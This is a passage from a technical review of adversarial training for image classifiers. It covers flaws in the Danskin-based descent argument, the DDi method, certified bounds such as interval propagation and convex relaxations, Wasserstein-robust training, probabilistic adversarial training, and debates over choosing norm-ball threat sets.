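Mądry and colleagues wanted a result that did not require a unique worst perturbation. According to their corollary, if $\bar\delta$ is any worst perturbation and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\bar\delta,y)$ is nonzero, then the negative of that gradient is a descent direction for the worst-case loss.

The proof sets $h=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\bar\delta,y)$ and applies Danskin's formula. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximizers, the maximum is at least the term it contributes:

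$$\phi'(\theta;h)\ \ge\ h^\top h=\lVert h\rVert_2^2>0.$$

This is correct, and it means that the worst-case loss rises along $+h$. But it does not follow that the loss falls along $-h$, which is the next step in the proof, because a function can rise in both directions at a kink. The step would be valid if the loss were differentiable, since reversing the direction would then reverse the sign of the rate of change.

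Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL in Lausanne, gives the shortest counterexample. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so that

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\theta\delta=|\theta|.$$

At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ ties for the maximum with a loss of zero. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, so by the corollary $-1$ should be a descent direction. But moving $\theta$ from 0 in either direction raises the worst-case loss $|\theta|$.

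In the previous example, $\theta=0$ is already the minimum, so no method could do better there. The next example uses a point that is not a minimum. Suppose the model has two parameters and the threat set contains two perturbations, $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, with losses $\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $\theta_1-2\theta_2$. At $\theta=(1,0)$ both losses equal 1, and their gradients are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$.

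| Step from $(1,0)$ | New $\theta$ | Loss under $\delta_a$ | Loss under $\delta_b$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 times $-(1,2)$ | $(0.9,-0.2)$ | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 times $-(1,0)$ | $(0.9,0)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

One training step on $\delta_a$ halves the loss under $\delta_a$ but raises the worst-case loss by 0.3, as Danskin's formula predicts. Along $-(1,2)$, the losses under the two maximizing perturbations change at rates $-5$ and $3$, and the worst-case loss changes at the larger rate. A smaller step doesn't help, because the worst-case loss becomes $1+3\eta$ for any learning rate $\eta$.

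The formula also shows that the direction $-h$ lowers the worst-case loss exactly when $h$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied perturbation. The corollary therefore still holds at a tie if the tied gradients have positive inner products with one another. Here the inner product of $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ is $-3$, so the corollary fails.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

The step along $-(1,0)$ in the table follows a general method, which is to move against the shortest vector $v$ in the convex hull of the tied gradients. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ it is the line segment between them, and the shortest vector on it is $(1,0)$. Every vector in the hull has an inner product of at least $\lVert v\rVert_2^2$ with $v$. So if $v$ isn't zero, a small enough step along $-v$ lowers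 the loss at every tied perturbation, and no other direction of the same length lowers the worst case faster. If $v$ is zero, as for $|\theta|$ at 0, no descent direction exists.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, a group at EPFL that included Cevher, published the correction. They gave a counterexample in which the gradient at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. They then turned the recipe into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the steps for a batch of images:

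1. Run the attack $M$ times from different starting points, which gives $M$ perturbed copies of the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on each copy with respect to $\theta$.
3. Find the weights, nonnegative and adding up to 1, that make the weighted average of these $M$ gradients as short as possible. This is a small quadratic program.
4. Rescale the resulting vector to length 1 and step in the opposite direction.

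The method takes roughly $M$ times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. With seven attack steps and ten copies, one update takes about 80 forward and backward passes instead of 8. The result also depends on which perturbations the method samples. If two perturbations tie for each of 100 images, the batch has $2^{100}$ tied combinations, and ten copies cover only ten of them. The gradient for an omitted combination may point in the opposite direction.

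### How often perturbations tie

The corollary's failure would matter little if ties were rare. In his talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reported, as the 2017 restart study had, that attacks from different starting points ended at distant perturbations with similar losses. The attacker can use any of these perturbations, but the gradients at them may be quite different, which is a problem for the defender.

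A near-tie between two perturbations is almost as bad as an exact tie, which will almost never occur in a network even when the losses are clustered. If the loss under $\delta_b$ in the table is lowered by 0.01, the losses at $(1,0)$ are 1 and 0.99. Then $\delta_a$ is the unique worst perturbation, the worst-case loss is differentiable there, and $-(1,2)$ is a descent direction. But a step in that direction reduces the worst-case loss only if the learning rate is below about 0.0033. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss rises to 1.29.

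There is also reason to expect more than one perturbation to tie for the highest loss late in training. At a minimum of the worst-case loss, either several perturbations tie or the single worst one has a loss gradient of zero with respect to the model's parameters, since otherwise a small step would lower the worst-case loss further. Training produces a tie when it lowers the loss at the worst perturbation until another has the same loss.

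### Results on CIFAR-10

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10. Robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable, on networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization. PGD still gave better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, which are the usual choice. They reported this as a limitation that current theory cannot explain.

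Cevher also presented an ablation that restored, one at a time, three things the theory leaves out. ReLU units break the smoothness condition. Batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the perturbations no longer act separately. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to each new one, so the parameters don't move along the computed direction.

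Better directions may not explain all of the gains. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applied DDi to language models that classify text and found that the rescaling in step 4 made them extremely confident. On film reviews, the average confidence on adversarial examples was 99.9% with rescaling and 86.2% without it, at nearly the same accuracy on clean text. Rescaling had the same effect on ordinary training. Such extreme confidence disrupts an attack's search, so the model looks more robust than it is until the evaluator divides its logits by a suitable constant. This is a reason to test any network trained with rescaled gradients against attacks that correct for overconfidence, though it doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 gains were an illusion.

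### Why one perturbation usually suffices

In his lectures, Cevher says that in practice the lack of descent does not seem to matter. Several things could explain this.

The attack runs again after every update. In the table, the bad step takes $\theta$ to $(0.9,-0.2)$, where $\delta_b$ is now the worst perturbation. The attack finds $\delta_b$, which gives the gradient $(1,-2)$, and another step of 0.1 takes $\theta$ to $(0.8,0)$. The worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.3 and then falls to 0.8. Momentum would smooth out the zigzag, because the average of the two gradients is $(1,0)$, the direction DDi would have used.

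For problems that are convex in $\theta$, there is a reason for this. In the convex version of Danskin's theorem, the convex hull of the tied gradients is the set of subgradients, the slopes of all the lines or planes that touch the worst-case loss at $\theta$ and never rise above it. Any single worst perturbation therefore gives a subgradient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the theorem in this way. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but a small enough step brings $\theta$ closer to the minimum. Suppose the full worst-case loss in the example is $|\theta_1|+2|\theta_2|$, which agrees with the table near $(1,0)$ and has its minimum at $(0,0)$. The bad step raises the loss by 0.3 but cuts the distance to the minimum from 1 to 0.92. With suitably shrinking steps, training on one worst perturbation at a time converges to the minimum. This result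 covers the linear models with convex losses, including the ties at zero weights, but not deep networks, whose loss isn't convex in $\theta$.

Averaging over the data may also help. If different images tie at different values of $\theta$, only a few tie at any one value, and the average worst-case loss can be smooth. A zero weight in a linear model is an exception because it makes every image tie at once.

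### Kinks from ReLU units

Danskin's theorem requires a gradient that is continuous in $\theta$. In networks with ReLU or max-pooling units, the gradient can jump where a ReLU turns on or off, or where a different input becomes the largest and the max-pooling unit outputs that one instead. Mądry and colleagues argued that these points have measure zero, so training will never reach them.

That argument would be convincing for randomly chosen inputs, but the attack doesn't choose its inputs at random. In any region where no unit switches, a ReLU network is linear in its input, so cross-entropy is convex in $\delta$. Each such region within the $\ell_\infty$ cube has flat sides, and a convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. So some worst perturbation in the cube is always either at a corner of the cube or exactly at a point where a unit switches.

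For example, two ReLU units can produce the loss $2-|\delta-\theta|$. With both $\theta$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, and the worst-case loss is 2 for every $\theta$, so its true gradient is zero. An attack that stops just above $\theta$ gives a gradient of $+1$, and one that stops just below gives $-1$. These errors average out if the attack stops on either side equally often, and they would slow training more than misdirect it.

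*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, replacing the gradient with the Clarke subdifferential, which at a kink is the set of all weighted averages of the nearby slopes. The subdifferential of the worst-case loss is the convex hull of the subdifferentials at all the worst perturbations. One condition is Clarke regularity, which holds for kinks that bend upward, like $|z|$, and fails for kinks that bend downward, like $-|z|$. The loss $2-|\delta-\theta|$ fails it. Any network in which a negative weight follows a ReLU unit can also fail it, and nearly every network has such a weight. Even where the condition holds, the result is still a convex hull, so ties between worst perturbations remain a problem.

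### Attacks that stop short of the maximum

Danskin's theorem requires exact maximizers, but PGD finds approximate ones. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) is typical of how researchers handled this. It presents the theorem as giving the gradient of the worst-case loss, omitting the condition that the maximizer be unique. It then concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply because the attack is inexact, and relies instead on the method's good empirical results.

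How much an inexact maximum distorts the gradient depends on the shape of the loss. In the earlier example $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ at $\theta=0.6$, an attack that stops at $\delta=0.5$ reaches a loss of 0.175 instead of 0.180, and the gradient is 0.5 instead of 0.6. More generally, suppose that the loss at distance $r$ from its only maximizer is lower by at least $\mu r^2/2$, and that the gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $Kr$ over that distance. An attack that misses the maximum loss by $e$ then gives a gradient that is wrong by at most

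$$K\sqrt{2e/\mu}.$$

With $K=\mu=1$ and $e=0.005$, the bound is 0.1, as in the example. The bound assumes that the loss has a single peak. When a network's loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height, an attack can nearly reach the maximum loss and still be far from the maximizer, so the developer can infer little about the gradient from a small $e$.

An attack that gets stuck can stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* illustrates this with a one-unit network and the problem

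$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\ \max(\theta\delta,0)^2.$$

At $\theta=1$, the worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, where the loss is 1 and its gradient in $\theta$ is 2. The loss is also flat at $\delta=0$, where both the loss and its gradient in $\theta$ are zero, so a training program that uses $\delta=0$ as the maximum never changes $\theta$. A random start partly solves the problem. Any start above zero climbs to $\delta=1$, but any start below zero stays on the flat part, so half the updates move $\theta$ in the right direction and the rest do nothing.

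### The restricted-set reply

Mądry and colleagues also addressed the case where PGD stops at a local maximum $\bar\delta$. They applied the theorem to a smaller set $S'$ inside $S$ in which $\bar\delta$ is the global maximum, so the gradient at $\bar\delta$ gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss over $S'$. They concluded that if $\bar\delta$ fools the network, a training step lowers the loss at that adversarial example and so makes progress toward a robust model.

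The claim about $S'$ holds if $\bar\delta$ is the only maximizer there; otherwise the corollary's mistake recurs. One can always ensure this by shrinking $S'$ to $\bar\delta$ alone. The conclusion is then that a small gradient step on a fixed input lowers the loss on that input, which is true of any input, including one with random noise added. The worst loss over the rest of $S$ may not fall. In the table, the loss at $\delta_a$ drops from 1 to 0.5, while the highest loss over all of $S$ rises to 1.3.

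Their other support is that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is evidence against frequent large increases like those in the table, because the attack started afresh on every batch and would often have found the perturbation whose loss had gone up. It is weaker evidence about the true worst case, because the loss can also fall when the attack becomes less effective, as happened in FGSM training.

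## Other treatments of the inner maximum: provable bounds and distributions, 2017 to 2026

PGD returns one point inside the threat set, so the loss there is at most the worst-case loss, however many steps the attack takes. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still labeled correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, within a perturbation budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that made the network label the image a 2.

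### Bounds from below and from above

Researchers who wanted a guarantee approached the maximum from the other side. They replaced the inner problem with an easier one whose answer is never too low, which gives a chain:

$$\text{loss found by an attack}\ \le\ \text{worst-case loss}\ \le\ \text{relaxed upper bound}.$$

For accuracy the order reverses, so a relaxation gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy.

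Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that the two ends of the chain also affect training differently. Minimizing the left end favors parameters that weaken the attack, as happened in FGSM training. Minimizing the right end steers training away from parameters where the bound is loose, because a loose bound raises the objective.

Exact solvers can compute the middle term, but in early 2018 they could take hours for a single input on a network with a few hundred hidden units. Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020) note in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* that robust optimization is NP-hard even for quadratic models when the threat set has flat sides, as the $\ell_\infty$ cube does.

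### An interval through a ReLU unit

Interval arithmetic gives the upper bound that takes the least computation. Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input, with values 0.6 and 0.3 and weights 2 and $-3$, and the adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

1. At the unperturbed pixels, the weighted sum is $1.2-0.9=0.3$.
2. The adversary can move this sum by at most $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, by the box formula from robust linear programs. The sum therefore lies between $-0.2$ and 0.8.
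3. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the range of the output, from 0 to 0.8.

Interval bound propagation repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for every logit. If the lowest possible logit of the correct label exceeds the highest possible logit of every other label, no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label.

The ranges can be too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. For example, a network might have one perturbation $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1 and two hidden units, $a=\max(\delta,0)$ and $b=\max(-\delta,0)$. If the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score is $2a+b-2.5$, the network answers correctly when this difference is negative.

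| How the lead is computed | Largest lead |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack that starts at a negative $\delta$ | $-1.5$ |
| True worst case, at $\delta=1$ | $-0.5$ |
| Interval bounds | $0.5$ |

The network is robust, but the interval bounds can't prove it. They allow $a$ and $b$ to equal 1 together, although $a$ needs $\delta=1$ and $b$ needs $\delta=-1$.

### A convex region around the outputs

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept track of some of this dependence. They considered the set of all logit vectors that the allowed perturbations can produce. For a ReLU network this set is not convex, so they enclosed it in a larger set that is. If a unit's input $\hat z$ ranges from $\ell<0$ to $u>0$, they replaced the equation $z=\max(\hat z,0)$ with three inequalities:

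$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

In the unit with two pixels, $\ell=-0.2$ and $u=0.8$. When the input is 0.3, the inequalities allow outputs from 0.3 to 0.4, while the interval allows anything from 0 to 0.8. In the toy network, the inequalities give $a\le(1+\delta)/2$ and $b\le(1-\delta)/2$. The lead is then at most $0.5\delta-1$, which never exceeds $-0.5$, and this proves that the network is robust. The bound isn't always exact. If a network subtracts $\max(\delta,0)$ from itself, the output is always 0, but the inequalities allow 0.5.

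Finding the point in the convex region where the correct label's margin over a given wrong label is smallest is a linear program, with a variable for every unit in the network. Solving one for each image and each wrong label would be far too slow for training. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, a second optimization problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound on the first. They showed that this dual has almost the same form as the network that computes gradients, so one modified backward pass produces a bound without a solver. The slow part is computing $\ell$ and $u$ for every unit, which takes a forward pass for each input coordinate and another for each unit whose range includes zero. Training on MNIST took about five hours and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

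The certificate also works on new inputs with unknown labels. A program can flag every image for which it can't certify the network's answer across the surrounding ball. It will then flag every image that a perturbation within the budget has changed from a right answer to a wrong one, along with some harmless images.

### Bounding the gradient over the whole ball

The 2015 penalties used only the gradient at the image itself. Raghunathan and colleagues used the largest gradient anywhere in the ball. The change in a function between two points is its gradient added up along the line that joins them, so for an $\ell_\infty$ budget

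$$f(x+\delta)\ \le\ f(x)+\varepsilon\max_{\lVert\delta'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\nabla f(x+\delta')\rVert_1.$$

Here $f$ is a wrong label's lead over the correct one. For the earlier one-coordinate loss $0.1+0.1\delta+2\delta^2$ with a budget of 0.6, the steepest slope in the range is 2.5. The bound is therefore $0.1+0.6\times2.5=1.6$, above the true worst loss of 0.88.

"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" (2018) bounds the largest gradient in a network with one hidden layer by letting the slope of each ReLU take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not an allowed input produces that combination. The resulting problem resembles maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Maximum cut has a convex approximation called a semidefinite relaxation, which optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues.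 The relaxed problem for the network depends only on the weights, so solving it once for each pair of labels covers every image.

Both groups found that a bound was useful mainly on networks trained to minimize it. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture. The network trained on the semidefinite bound had a certified error of 35% by that bound and 99% by Wong and Kolter's. The network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound had a certified error of 26% by that bound and 93% by the semidefinite one. Under PGD, their errors were only 15% and 22%, so a bound near 100% does not show that a network is vulnerable. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter relaxation for any ReLU network. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not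 been trained on it.

### Training on a loose bound

Interval bounds are usually the loosest of these, yet Gowal and colleagues obtained better certified results with them on most of the benchmarks they tried. They compute the cross-entropy with the correct label at its lowest possible logit and every other label at its highest, then mix this with the ordinary loss. The perturbation budget starts at zero and grows slowly during training, which their experiments showed to be necessary.

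Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for PGD training and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. This speed allowed larger networks and more tuning. The networks also adapted during training until the bound was tight. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the interval bound gave an upper limit of 68.44% on the error, and a much slower method built on an exact solver lowered that limit only to 67.96%.

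The table gives error rates these groups had reached by the end of 2018. The true worst-case error of each certified network lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Training bound | Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, certified training | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | MNIST, 0.1 | | 4.2% | 15% | 35% |
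| Convex region | MNIST, 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Interval | MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| Interval | MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| Interval | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| Interval | ImageNet at $64\times64$ pixels, 1/255 | 48.84% | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

On MNIST, the guarantee lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered it by 34 points. The certified CIFAR-10 network classified 49.5% of unaltered images correctly and provably classified 32.0% correctly under any allowed perturbation. The wide PGD-trained network of 2017 had classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked images correctly, but the second figure was measured with an attack and is not a guarantee. Within their time limit, Gowal and colleagues could not certify anything useful about the PGD-trained networks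 in their own comparison.

### An adversary who moves the whole distribution

Certified training keeps the norm ball and bounds the maximum inside it. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead changes what the adversary may do, so that the maximum becomes easy to find. It starts from distributionally robust optimization, in which the adversary replaces the data distribution $\mathcal D$ with a nearby distribution $P$, much as Nature does in Wald's game.

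The Wasserstein distance measures how near. Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of moving an example from $z_0$ to $z$. Then $W_c(P,\mathcal D)$ is the average cost of the cheapest plan that turns $\mathcal D$ into $P$. Changing a label costs infinity, so the adversary moves only inputs. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,W_c(P,\mathcal D)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[L(\theta,z)\big].$$

Because the budget $\rho$ limits the average cost, the adversary may leave most images unchanged and make large changes to those near a decision boundary, as with the shared budget in Xu and colleagues' theorem on support vector machines.

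For a deep network this problem is intractable at an arbitrary $\rho$. Sinha and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed budget and charged the adversary a price $\gamma$ for each unit of cost:

$$\max_P\ \big\{\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[L(\theta,z)]-\gamma W_c(P,\mathcal D)\big\}.$$

Since $W_c$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, the adversary is in effect choosing a plan. Each example's destination contributes its own loss minus its own cost, and nothing ties one example to another any longer. The maximum can therefore move inside the average:

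$$\mathbb E_{z_0\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_z\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big].$$

This is adversarial training with a price on distance in place of a ball.

### Why a high price makes the problem concave

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upward at a rate of at most $\beta$ in any direction. If the cost is half the squared distance, $\gamma$ times the cost curves upward at exactly $\gamma$. The loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost therefore curves downward at a rate of at least $\gamma-\beta$, so when $\gamma>\beta$ it is strongly concave and has a single maximizer. Gradient ascent finds this maximizer quickly, and because it is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient of the maximum with respect to the model parameters.

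For the loss $0.1+0.1\delta+2\delta^2$, $\beta$ is 4:

| Price $\gamma$ | Loss minus price | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.1+0.1\delta-0.5\delta^2$ | $\delta=0.1$ |
| 4.2 | $0.1+0.1\delta-0.1\delta^2$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
| 3 | $0.1+0.1\delta+0.5\delta^2$ | as far as the input can go |

A high penalty on perturbations makes the inner maximization easy and keeps the perturbation small. Sinha and colleagues proved that, with such a penalty, stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as in ordinary training.

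They also obtained a certificate that, for any budget $\rho$, the worst-case expected loss is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average penalized maximum. At $\gamma=5$ the penalized maximum in the example is 0.105, so the bound is $0.105+5\rho$. Moving the input by 0.1 corresponds to $\rho=0.005$, where the bound equals the true worst loss, 0.13. Moving it by 0.6 corresponds to $\rho=0.18$, where the bound is 1.005 and the true worst loss is 0.88. On a fixed test set, the bound holds as stated. Extending it from a sample to the data distribution adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows but may be too large to be useful for deep networks.

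The guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU's slope jumps and so no finite $\beta$ exists. Sinha and colleagues proved that computing the inner maximum for these networks is NP-hard, and they used smooth units instead. On MNIST, their chosen penalty made the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. With half that penalty, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them, and they describe the method in that range as a heuristic like other methods. Their method was more robust than PGD training to small perturbations and less robust to large ones, particularly in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Penalizing squared $\ell_\infty$ distance doesn't help, because that distance stays the same when any coordinate but the largest moves a little, so the penalty adds no downward curvature in those directions.

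### The norm ball as a special case

Training against shifts in the data distribution becomes ordinary adversarial training when the Wasserstein distance that limits the shift has infinite order. The distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th powers of the distances moved and takes the $p$-th root. Suppose the optimal plan moves half the images by 2 and leaves the rest in place. The Wasserstein distance is then 1 for $p=1$, 1.41 for $p=2$ and 1.87 for $p=10$, and it approaches 2, the longest single move, as $p$ grows. At infinite order, a limit of $\varepsilon$ therefore means that no image moves farther than $\varepsilon$, so the adversary does best by moving each image to the highest-loss point within $\varepsilon$ of it.

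The penalized form reduces to the standard objective when the penalty for moving an input is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it, whatever the penalty's weight. This penalty adds no curvature inside the ball, so the argument that the inner problem is concave fails for the standard objective.

The certificate also covers an adversary who moves every image by at most $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$ distance, because the average transport cost is then at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ and the bound at $\rho=\varepsilon^2/2$ applies.

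### From the worst point to a sample

Sinha and colleagues' adversary still changes each image into a single worst-case image. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, replaced that image with a random draw from a distribution over altered images. The distribution is a Gaussian centered on the original, which favors small changes, multiplied by $e^{cL}$, which favors high loss more strongly as the constant $c$ increases. They sample from it by taking gradient steps with random noise added at each one.

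They target probabilistic robustness, the probability that the answer stays correct under a random Gaussian perturbation. They derive a lower bound on it from the divergence between two distributions, which simplifies to the same kind of bound as for the robust risk. The probability of a wrong answer is at most the average loss under the noise divided by 0.69, so lowering that average loss raises the lower bound.

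Adversarial sampling helps estimate that average, because rare perturbations with high loss contribute much of it and plain sampling often misses them. Suppose 90% of the noise gives a loss of 0.1 and 10% gives a loss of 2. With $c=1$, adversarial sampling draws from the high-loss region 43% of the time. Weighting each sample by $e^{-L}$ corrects for this and recovers the noise average, 0.29. Without the weights the average is 0.91, and the maximum is 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient computed with the weights approaches the gradient under plain noise as the number of samples grows. In the limit, the method becomes training on random noise.

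Their program is far from that limit. It draws one perturbation per image, computes the weights across the batch, and replaces $c$ in the weights with 0.001. An image with a loss of 5 then gets a weight 0.5% smaller than one with a loss of 0.1, so the program minimizes something close to the unweighted average. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small residual network.

| Training | No perturbation | Random perturbations, largest scale tested | PGD |
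|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 16.36% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

The method was 3.6 points more accurate than PGD training against random perturbations and 13.3 points less accurate against PGD. Removing the weights lowered accuracy against random perturbations by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and made no difference for the same network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

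An average is easier to measure than a maximum because anyone can estimate it by sampling. If 10,000 random perturbations of an image all leave the model's answer unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such perturbations would change it. That is a useful guarantee against a noisy camera, but an attacker who can search needs only one point in the remaining 0.03%.

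## Choosing the threat set, 2014 to 2026

Because a small robust risk implies nothing about perturbations outside the threat set, the developer has to decide beforehand which changes matter. A useful set meets two requirements:

- It contains the changes an adversary can actually make. An attacker will use whatever the set leaves out.
- Every perturbation in it preserves the true label, meaning the label that people would give. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, training rewards the model for still answering 3.

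Enlarging the set helps with the first requirement and hurts the second. Most researchers have settled on an $\ell_\infty$ ball with a small budget.

### Why the $\ell_\infty$ ball became the default

According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Goodfellow and colleagues originally chose the $\ell_\infty$ norm because digital sensors don't register changes below a certain size in any pixel, so a classifier shouldn't react to them either. The paper calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". The sensor argument also doesn't justify the budgets in use, since cameras do register a change of 8 brightness steps.

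A second reason is that a ball gives labels to images nobody has labeled. Testing a classifier away from its dataset normally requires people to label every new image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the ball as a way to avoid this, since each point near a labeled image takes that image's label. This works better for some norms than for others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for MNIST digits that are close together but have different labels, and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in $\ell_2$ distance. Their $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.996, almost the full range of a pixel. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 around the 7 therefore excludes the 9, even though it allows perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$. An $\ell_2$ ball large enough to contain all those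 perturbations would also contain the 9.

The $\ell_\infty$ ball is also convenient because projecting onto it only requires clipping each coordinate, and the worst perturbation of a linear score is the budget times a vector of signs.

The budgets rest on precedent. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25 on MNIST, and Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Neither 0.3 nor 8/255 came from measuring what people can see, and both probably lasted because researchers need a common budget to compare defenses.

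### How much the ball assumes and how much it omits

At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 stored values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 levels, unless it is close to 0 or 255. The ball therefore contains about $17^{3072}\approx10^{3780}$ images, and the objective assumes that all of them have the same label.

An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 is small compared with the space around it. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, its farthest corner is at $\ell_2$ distance 1.74 from the original, while two such images can be up to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$ apart. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two photographs, of a dog and a horse, that a neural network classified as a "cat" and a "truck" after a slight rotation and shift. People still see the same animals, but the altered images are at least 15.83 away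 in $\ell_2$ distance and 0.87 in $\ell_\infty$ distance. A budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same gray, so no $\ell_\infty$ ball can include these altered photographs without also including images that people can't recognize.

### What attackers do

Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues objected that papers on defenses rarely describe a real attacker. They sorted attackers by the inputs they may submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

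| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
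| Any input at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

The norm ball comes closest to the first row of the table. Gilmer and colleagues found easier attacks in the scenarios other researchers had used as motivation. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

An attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier. In 2017, it raised a wide CIFAR-10 network's error on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%, which reduced the average number of tries the attacker needs from about 21 to 8.

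To test an attacker who only has to preserve content, Gilmer and colleagues left the strokes of MNIST digits alone and changed the background freely. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified every such image. A simpler attack, which drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, needed no access to the network's parameters and took a median of 6 tries to cause an error. Training with a larger perturbation budget would not solve this, because a ball large enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

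Goodfellow disagreed with the co-authors about unaltered images. In Goodfellow's view, the right balance between ordinary and adversarial accuracy depends on how often an attacker is present. The wide networks of 2017 show how this works. PGD training cost 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained 42.3 points under 20-step PGD. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from a PGD attacker, PGD training is more accurate overall when

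$$7.9\,(1-p)<42.3\,p,$$

which means when $p$ exceeds about 16%. The calculation assumes that the attacker stays inside the ball, which is what Gilmer and colleagues doubted.

Their criticism applies to claims about security. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 it mostly hadn't.

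### What people see inside a norm ball

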